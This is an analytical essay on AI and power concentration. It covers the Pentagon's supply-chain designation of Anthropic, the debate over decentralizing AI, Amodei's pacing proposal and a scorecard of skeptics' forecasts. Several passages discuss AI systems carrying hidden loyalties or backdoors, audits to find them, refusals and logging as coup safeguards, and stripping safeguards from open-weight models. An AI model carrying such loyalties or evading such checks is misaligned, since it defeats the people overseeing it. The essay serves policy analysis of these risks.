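That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, "lawful" is a weak limit, because a government could compile a detailed file on every citizen without breaking any existing law.

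On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives, called their concerns "understandable", and gave them three days to agree. If they didn't, the department would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Formal letters designating Anthropic a supply chain risk followed in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the government had never before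 applied such a designation to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misapplied the first statute. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that a week after the ruling, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The designation under the second statute was still in force, so the official was not necessarily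 defying the court.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The statute covers those who sabotage or "manipulate" a system, and the majority held that this doesn't require bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed in dissent, arguing that Congress had meant to stop covert sabotage, not a contractor who openly enforces its contract terms.

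CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could let the government use the statute to coerce other suppliers in the same way. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral, since it filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but Henderson made much the same point in the dissent. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

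Each side can accuse the other of taking too much power. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and few people would want arms manufacturers to choose a country's wars.

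It is an argument for changing suppliers, though, which the department was free to do. Lin (2026) said in the injunction of March 26 that the department could move to other AI providers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. The argument is not a reason to make a company that produces aircraft parts stop using Claude in its accounts department.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call the designation a "concerning" example of government control over AI. It is also a good example of ordinary power concentration. A president and a cabinet secretary tried to punish a company for refusing their terms, and the company could still go to court. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. The department wanted to be able to do whatever the law allowed, and nothing in Lin's account of the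 facts shows that it planned mass surveillance.

However, a supplier's refusal gives little protection. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the department used the model. Unlike a soldier, who knows about an order before refusing it, Anthropic might never have known if anyone had broken its terms. Hegseth also told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one capable supplier accepts the government's terms, refusals by all the others do little to limit what the government can do.

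### From ordinary to extreme concentration

AI is already concentrating power in these cases, but none of them is the extreme concentration that would be a catastrophe. The Chinese government rules about a sixth of humanity, Nvidia's customers can design their own chips, and the Pentagon has had to defend itself in court. The cases therefore don't show by themselves that modest AI threatens a catastrophe. To show that, someone would have to explain how the power would become permanent and spread to the rest of the world.

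Some feared steps toward it have also failed to appear. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI-generated fakes to mislead voters on a large scale. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use in that year's elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. Half involved no intent to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Production cost was apparently never the main limit on political lies. This is good evidence against one fear, though it is two years old, and a fake video is a cruder tool than a chatbot that millions of people ask for advice. Because the evidence concerns persuasion, it gives no reason to doubt the Chinese results, where AI worked by identifying people.

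The better argument that gradual entrenchment could become irreversible is that each step damages the means of undoing it. A government that weakens the courts faces fewer lawsuits over what it does to newspapers, and with fewer newspapers it has less to fear from the next election. If surveillance also lets it find protest organizers before a protest starts, then protest, the last way to force it to change course, becomes much harder. None of these steps needs advanced AI. Beraja and colleagues add an economic mechanism, a possible equilibrium in which AI keeps an autocracy in power and the autocracy keeps funding AI.

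The paper's own historical parallels suggest that such an equilibrium might not last. It cites aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemical engineering in imperial Germany as earlier cases in which an undemocratic state and an advanced industry strengthened each other. Imperial Germany collapsed in 1918 after losing a war, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 amid economic failure and a split among its leaders. Neither state had facial recognition, but it probably would not have prevented Germany's defeat or the Soviet Union's economic failure.

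Autocracies end in several ways, and surveillance of the public helps prevent only some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entrenched regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, half of it from popular unrest and half from other causes, such as defeat in war, economic collapse, palace coups and succession disputes.

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|
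| 2% (no AI surveillance) | about 13% |
| 1% (AI removes all unrest) | about 37% |
| 0.1% (AI also removes nearly everything else) | about 90% |

Preventing every popular uprising nearly triples the regime's chance of lasting a century. That is terrible for the people living under it, but the regime is still more likely than not to fall within that time. To make it nearly permanent, AI would also have to prevent almost every other cause of collapse. Modest AI might help against palace coups, since a ruler can monitor generals as well as students, but it helps much less with wars, bad harvests or the ruler's death. A system that could reliably manage an economy, win wars and govern without ambitious subordinates would be close to transformative AI, so it would fall outside the residual risk.

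The regime would also have to extend its power over everyone else. Chinese companies have exported surveillance technology, and Beraja and colleagues identified 176 such deals involving the companies they studied. Buying these systems helps a government control its own population, but it doesn't put that government under Beijing's control. A world of twenty secure autocracies with rival armies would be grim, and almost everyone in it would have lost political freedom, but no very small group would rule all of it.

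So the remaining risk of extreme concentration is small, much smaller than the evidence on surveillance might at first suggest. But zero is hard to defend, since small groups have often captured states without AI, and the Chinese study shows existing AI making such a state harder to resist. A skeptic can therefore still rank concentration above misalignment, but how far above depends on guesses about how long regimes last.

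Ordinary concentration of power is already under way, so addressing it does not depend on guesses about future AI. Someone sure that AI will stay modest has good reason to work on police surveillance, the terms of military contracts and the division of income between owners and workers. These problems are serious enough to justify the effort even if they are not permanent catastrophes.

They matter for another reason to people who expect transformative AI after a long delay. Whoever holds power when it arrives will have the first chance to use it. Suppose a government spends the next thirty years using modest AI to weaken its courts, watch its opponents and deter its suppliers from objecting. All of this could still be reversible in 2056. But if AI that can replace soldiers and officials becomes available that year, few people will be able to stop the government from buying it. In the formula,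 this danger raises P(risk | T), not the residual risk.

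## Whether the case for decentralizing AI survives low expectations

The usual protection against concentrated power is to spread it out. For AI, that means many companies building it, many people able to run it, and more than one authority making the rules. Forethought's coup report recommends much of this because AI may replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much of it too, although they expect people to stay in charge of AI for decades. A skeptic who dismisses the risk of an AI-enabled coup can therefore still want to decentralize AI, but needs reasons that hold even if AI's capabilities stay modest.

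### Reasons that don't need powerful AI

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, which means building society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments can attempt nonproliferation through export controls, licenses for building or distributing models, or bans on open-weight models. With limited exceptions, Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures make AI risks worse in the long run. One slide from a talk on their work reads "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence" and includes the objection that many defenses against superintelligence would concentrate both corporate and government power.

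Part of their case is that if thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. Their example is the worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software.

If 1,000 hospitals all depend on a single model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in any year, there is a 10% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together. If they split evenly among five unrelated models, each with the same 10% chance, the average number affected is still 100 a year, but the chance that all of them fail together drops to 1 in 100,000. Smaller failures become more common, since the chance that at least one of the five models has a flaw is about 41%. Hospitals should usually accept that trade, because when 200 of them fail, the other 800 can take their patients. The real benefit would be smaller, since companies train their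 models in similar ways on much of the same text.

Nonproliferation would also leave customers with fewer companies to buy from. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access to leading models that safety research requires, so a policy meant to make AI safer could reduce the number of people working on safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want several regulators, ideally competing with one another, which they call polycentricity. If one agency controls everything, a company or a president only has to win over that agency. In Anthropic's recent dispute with the Pentagon, for example, the company could ask a court to overrule the officials who had punished it.

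Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses earlier cases to support their distrust of state coercion. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the history is mixed, since the country accepted much wider FBI surveillance after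 terrorists began using dynamite.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that nonproliferation can work. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, but they see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They dismiss hardware a little too quickly, because a government that controlled TSMC's chip factories would have a great deal of control over AI. Their stronger argument is that better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a given capability needs. A government that wanted to keep that capability scarce would have to tighten its controls every year, and if it had relied on scarcity alone, society would be unprepared when the controls failed.

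None of these arguments assumes that AI will become transformative. They would apply to a world in which models stopped improving tomorrow.

### Four kinds of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four categories in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The broadest protects the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labor markets. Another builds the capacity that later measures depend on, through funding for research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public knowledge of AI. A third, more direct category includes early warning systems, defenses against known dangers, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, mandatory incident reporting, and incentives for defenders such as software makers to adopt AI.

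They call all of these "no regret" policies because the policies help whatever happens to AI. The label is fair if it doesn't imply that the policies are free. A government that spends money on early warning systems can't spend it on hospitals, and a skeptic may think the hospitals need it more.

The remaining category covers competition (including the release of open models), making AI widely available for defense, and polycentric regulation, so it includes most of what people mean by decentralizing AI. It is also the only category that Narayanan and Kapoor admit could backfire, because these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend that policymakers "cautiously pursue" these policies for now and get better prepared to change course if AI develops differently.

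In the hospital example, diversity helped because each failure was local and the other hospitals could absorb it. If the five models were instead transformative systems, any one of which could do permanent damage to everyone if misaligned, the relevant figure would be the chance that at least one is misaligned, rather than an average. That chance is 10% with a single system and 41% with five.

That calculation assumes that four sound systems can't stop an unsound fifth. If they can, having several systems is again a protection. Forethought's discussion of secret loyalties relies on this protection, with rival projects of similar strength watching each other's systems in high-stakes settings. Whether decentralization is dangerous under poor alignment therefore depends a lot on whether attack or defense has the advantage, which nobody yet knows for future systems.

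Open weights are the hardest case. Researchers can study an open model in ways its developer might not allow, and companies can use it without permission. But whoever downloads a model can also retrain it, so any alignment the developer achieved lasts only until someone decides to undo it. "Readiness to change course" also means less here. A government can cancel a contract or split up a company, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so it can only change course on the next model.

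*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which developers decide how openly to release each model after a rigorous risk assessment. This would fit the caution Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But the paper also finds that developers and governments have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, so for now each company decides how cautious to be.

### How the coup report's remedies compare

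Forethought assumes far more powerful AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but recommends many of the same policies. It wants developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use them internally, whistleblowers to be protected, and defenders to get hacking tools before anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor would have few objections to these proposals.

On access, Forethought is more selective than a general defender of open models. It says that publishing everything would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. It therefore divides them by type:

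- Developers should usually share strategic advice widely, so that no politician has a much better adviser than everyone else.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to people securing critical systems, with several parties watching for anyone who exploits a flaw instead of fixing it.
- Employees and auditors should have the systems that do AI research, because otherwise they could not detect a hidden loyalty that those systems had helped to plant.
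- Few people should have military capabilities, but several government bodies should oversee them.

Even when capabilities are dangerous, Forethought mainly wants more than one actor to have access. A capability shared among auditors, safety institutes and both branches of government poses far less risk of a coup than one held by a single office, and far less risk from terrorists than one on the public internet. People overlook this middle option when they treat closed access as the only alternative to open weights.

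Both sides also prefer several suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a flaw shared across systems, while Forethought worries that a single company could plant the same hidden loyalty in every weapon an army buys. Forethought adds that no one person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. A skeptic about coups could still support buying from several suppliers, since the army could switch when one of them fails or raises its prices.

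A single national AI project would also worry both sides. Forethought objects that outsiders could not check the project's systems and that nobody could trust the project to check its own. The project would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best models. Forethought would still accept centralization if it is necessary to reduce other risks, but asks for safeguards against a coup within the project in that case. This exception matters mostly to people who take misalignment seriously.

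The clearest disagreement is over what models should refuse to do. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also wants developers to log how people use the systems, and even to have the systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give a different view of such central control, listing as an example of the nonproliferation mindset systems that make safety decisions under a developer's policy because users can't be trusted. They would rather place control as far down as possible in the chain from governments to developers, deployers and individual users. They also think refusals work badly, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud.

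Forethought concedes that parts of a coup can look like ordinary lobbying, so it wants people to review records of use over many sessions and not rely only on the model's refusals. But giving the deployer control doesn't help when the deployer is the head of state. In that case a rule built into the model may be the only remaining safeguard, although a leader with enough influence over the developer could have it removed. Open weights would make both the refusals and the records easy to avoid.

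Most of Forethought's measures do little to prevent coups if AI's capabilities stay modest, but some have other benefits. An auditor who searches a model for hidden loyalties may find an ordinary backdoor, and an army that divides authority over its drones is safer from reckless generals as well as treacherous ones.

### Thompson and extraordinary intervention

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. Thompson pointed out that "normal" technologies had produced monopolies that required government intervention, such as Standard Oil and AT&T, and periods of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up. So even a government that accepted the normal view would have a lot to do about monopolies and safety.

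Thompson went further on safety, concluding that AI's dangers compel the government to create "extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan quote the essay in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson's reason was that AI's risks surprise even its developers. A government can't prepare defenses against a danger nobody has noticed, so it may have to hold the product back.

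Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the case for an intervention should be stronger the more of these features it has:

1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that someone expects but nobody has yet demonstrated. This counts for more if there is a less restrictive way to address the danger.
2. It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose general-purpose tool a criminal misuses.
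3. It bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral action.

By this standard, they consider testing before release fairly mild, and they say that done well it would give defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on chips modest, though not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation. Licensing every powerful model and banning open weights would be much more extraordinary. They challenge advocates of intervention to say where they would stop, and whether they would, for example, restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

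The challenge is fair, but Kapoor and Narayanan face it too. Their call for readiness implies that they would accept limits on open models under some conditions, so their opponents can ask what those conditions are. Their other main argument, that restrictions gain only a few months, is weaker than it sounds, because a short delay can be very useful to defenders who have a plan for it, as Project Glasswing's participants did.

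Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the biggest weakness in their approach, which is that resilience requires more of government than restriction does. Legislators have to find money, agencies have to work together, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small public offices have to improve their defenses, whereas a president can restrict a company with a signature. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps supported, such as transparency and protection for safety researchers. A decentralized defense may need a more capable central government than the United States has now.

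Others have reached similar conclusions without accepting the whole normal-technology view. In June, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could consolidate power in a few companies and agencies while computer systems stayed vulnerable. In July, RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argued that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, while allowing that AI could become much more advanced. An article in Lawfare argued that if the administration doesn't build expertise and resilience now, the next jump in capability could leave it to choose between a crackdown and simply accepting the new model.

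### The dispute over Amodei's pacing plan

Thompson's idea was vague, but by the end of November Amodei (2026) had made a detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a federal law on the most advanced AI. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

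Two of the proposals would restrict development directly. One is a speed limit, which would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. The other would let the government block the public release, internal use or training of models that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies can afford and new ones can't. He explained that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He is right about the economics, since a $10 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $20 billion a year and would bankrupt one with $5 million.

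But Amodei's rules are for frontier companies and new frontier models, so whether they would harm small firms depends on how the law defines "frontier". If the definition stays fixed while the technology improves, it will cover small companies within a few years. If it moves with the technology, next year a small firm could release, without any checks, a model as capable as one that needed an audit this year. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

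Other critics don't trust the author. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay that preceded this plan, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators inside Anthropic to bank examiners, and Karpf (2026) added in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can punish a bank. Karpf's side could also cite ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which reported in November a finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

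The November plan would make evaluation a legal duty, which answers part of Karpf's objection, but it doesn't settle who would write the law. For most of the autumn, nobody in Washington was writing one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

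Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objected that the plan was too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Using the group's model of AI progress, Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the model's developers expect very rapid progress. But if even they find the delay this short, the wait is hard to describe as a severe burden on the industry.

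The plan has mixed results on Kapoor and Narayanan's three tests. It is certainly precautionary, but if the feared harm is misalignment, it restricts the right people, because the developer is the responsible party. A law passed by Congress would also be a normal use of government, more so than the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Defenders of decentralization should look most closely at the power to block models. Officials who punished a supplier over contract terms could use that power to punish a laboratory, and a "defined administrative process" protects a company only if somebody independent enforces it.

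Part of the plan is decentralizing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable when their carelessness causes harm. This is close to the polycentric regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor want. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes such regulation already taking shape in November, when California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill with a federal floor.

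Amodei and Narayanan, a leading advocate of the normal view, now hold surprisingly similar views on recursive self-improvement. In a Substack note, Narayanan argues that people keep control of AI research as long as enough of its steps still go through them. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could end that control. Narayanan considers the loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. In their 2025 essay, he and Kapoor had agreed with regulators' focus on the use of AI rather than its development.

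AI companies still disagree about open models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Neither is neutral, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open one.

### Skeptics who want no special rules

Low expectations can also lead people to think that AI needs no rules of its own. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, published in April, Prakash (2026) compared Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview to OpenAI's 2019 claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, which turned out to be false, and advised ignoring such hype. The comparison looks worse after Glasswing's findings, since GPT-2 did nothing similar.

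Prakash rejects the special danger but still wants decentralization. In the same article, Prakash calls for an urgent push for open models to protect India's security and digital sovereignty. A country that depends on American models could lose access to them if American foreign policy changed, and that would be a serious problem even if the models never improved again.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticizes President Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone with low expectations of AI could defend Trump's conclusion by pointing out that competition law, liability and procurement rules already exist. But those laws disperse power only when officials enforce them, and applying them to AI still means deciding how many companies should supply an army or who may inspect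 a model. A skeptic can reasonably reject new rules written for superintelligence, but it is harder to justify having no AI policy at all on the grounds that AI will be modest.

### How high a priority decentralization deserves

The table rates the main policies in three possible futures. The ratings are rough judgments based on the arguments above.

| Policy | AI stays modest | Transformative AI, good alignment | Transformative AI, poor alignment |
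|---|---|---|---|
| Free press and other democratic institutions | Helps | Helps, if people keep some leverage | Helps a little |
| Transparency, audits and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps a lot against secret loyalties | Helps a lot |
| Stronger cyber and biological defenses | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless AI overwhelms them |
| Several suppliers for armies and governments | Helps | Helps a lot | **Uncertain:** systems can check each other, but one bad one may be enough |
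| Monitored access for many trusted parties | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps if security is strong |
| Open weights for the most capable models | Helps | **Mixed:** ends exclusive access but arms attackers | **Harms:** nobody can recall or correct every copy |
| Several regulators | Helps | Helps | **Uncertain:** the weakest may set the standard |
| A wait before new models improve their successors | Small cost, little benefit | Helps by slowing the leader | Helps, though perhaps by only months |
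| One centralized AI project | Harms | Harms a lot | **May help,** if the project is careful |

The effect switches between helpful and harmful in only a few rows. Open weights go from helpful to harmful as AI becomes transformative and alignment gets worse, while a centralized project goes from harmful to helpful. The wait is nearly useless if recursive self-improvement never takes off, but it also wouldn't do much damage. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) defends the view that it never will.

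Someone who dismisses extreme power concentration can therefore still give decentralization high priority, because a shared flaw could shut down thousands of hospitals, a few sellers can overcharge everyone else, and governments already punish suppliers that refuse their terms. These reasons are enough to justify competition policy, several suppliers and independent regulators. But someone who has dismissed the danger of permanent oligarchy can't call these measures a defense against it, or use it to make the ordinary dangers sound more urgent.

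Open weights need a further argument, because their value depends on the forecast. Suppose publishing the next leading model brings a benefit of 1 if AI stays modest, extra damage of 50 if AI becomes transformative and poorly aligned, and no net effect if it becomes transformative and well aligned. If half of the transformative futures are poorly aligned, publishing is worthwhile only when the probability of transformative AI is below about 4%. A skeptic who puts that probability at 5% should keep the model closed. These numbers are made up, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this, but a small chance of a large and irreversible harm can outweigh a very likely benefit. Today's weaker models could do much less damage, so the same skeptic can consistently support publishing those.

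A skeptic has less reason to support Forethought's more specialized remedies, with some exceptions. Searching every model for secret loyalties would be expensive, and it makes sense as a priority only for someone who thinks AI could become good enough to act on them. A rule that armies must buy from several companies, or that no single official can command all of their drones, would be worth having even if the drones never got smarter, and it is much easier to adopt before the army has built everything around one supplier.

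## The tests skeptics have set and the results by late 2026

A skeptic's estimate of the chance of transformative AI, whether 1%, 5% or much higher, should depend partly on how accurate skeptical forecasts have been. Narayanan and Kapoor have made several forecasts that outsiders can check, some jointly with the "AI 2027" team, which expects much faster progress.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor said would happen

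"AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the remaining error in such tasks comes from chance, which leaves AI little room to do better. They set no deadline, and they admitted that they didn't know how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

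The same month, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, proposed a test of what would change Narayanan's mind. She asked him to suppose that 2025 or 2026 brought a general-purpose personal assistant that "worked out of the box", could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan replied that this "would definitely be a big shift". He said that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week because they thought only capability was missing. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

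The joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025 added four more commitments.

| Made | Expectation | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at geopolitical forecasting | No date | Holding, but the human lead has almost gone |
| April 2025 | Nor at persuading people "against their own self-interest" | No date | Open |
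| April 2025 | A general-purpose assistant that works out of the box would be "a big shift" | End of 2026 | Apparently not met |
| November 2025 | It is "possible" that AI will saturate every capability benchmark in that year's leading model reports | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| November 2025 | It would be no great surprise if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | Holding so far |
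| November 2025 | AI will probably "not be able to independently discover new science" | Early 2029 | Wrong for mathematics, open elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI deployed within a decade would mean the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" | November 2035 | Not triggered |

A model saturates a benchmark when it matches or beats expert humans on everything in it. The two sides' benchmarks included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and several tests of programming and AI research. By late 2026, models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025.

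That counts for less as a successful prediction than it sounds. Someone who calls an event "possible", or says a failure wouldn't surprise them, isn't wrong if it doesn't happen. Only the expectations about forecasting, persuasion, discovery and strong AGI could turn out wrong.

The two sides had tried to find tests that better distinguish their views. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Nicholas Carlini (who wrote the statement's first draft) and an "AI 2027" writer spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Most of what AI does before 2029 will therefore fit both views, and a result that both sides expected is no reason to prefer either view.

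Narayanan has a partial defense of vagueness. He told Cotra that forecasters like questions with a clear yes or no, which pushes them toward very narrow ones. The Knight essay's example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but passing exams doesn't show that a machine can do anyone's job. Narayanan would rather collect many indicators for each worldview and let people judge which one fits better. That is reasonable, though people could easily read the indicators as confirming what they already believed.

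### Mathematics

Both sides were most clearly wrong in expecting that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that under a smooth outside force they can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. It is less clear how much the agents did on their own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released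 their own proof of blowup without any outside force, produced with a lot of help from AI, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

The October manuscripts are better evidence of independence. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made headway on roughly one in eleven. People chose the problems, but in most cases they don't seem to have steered the work. OpenAI withdrew only three of the papers the next day, all with the same sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers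 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the proof came out of work with Claude and also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. On the same day, other mathematicians announced a proof of the general form that they had found without AI. The Anthropic proof is spectacular evidence of what AI can do, but it is not evidence that AI was needed, and a mathematician was involved throughout.

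For mathematics, the 2029 expectation was wrong by more than two years. Nobody who read "independently discover new science" in November 2025 would have guessed that the phrase allowed for hundreds of new mathematical results within a year. A defender could say that mathematics isn't science, and this objection has some merit. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new scientific and social knowledge will often require experiments on people or organizations, which societies shouldn't allow anyone to scale up quickly. In the Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of medicine, where the hard part is clinical trials that can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

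### The reply that mathematics is easy to check

Narayanan's stronger reply is that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify. He made this point in July 2026, before the autumn results, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects every step of a formal proof. Developers can therefore train a model without a human teacher, by letting it attempt a problem many thousands of times and rewarding only the attempts that pass. After training, they can run thousands of copies on one problem and keep whichever proof works. Failed attempts waste only computing time. A lawyer has no such checker for a legal strategy, and a government can't try 10,000 economic policies and keep the best.

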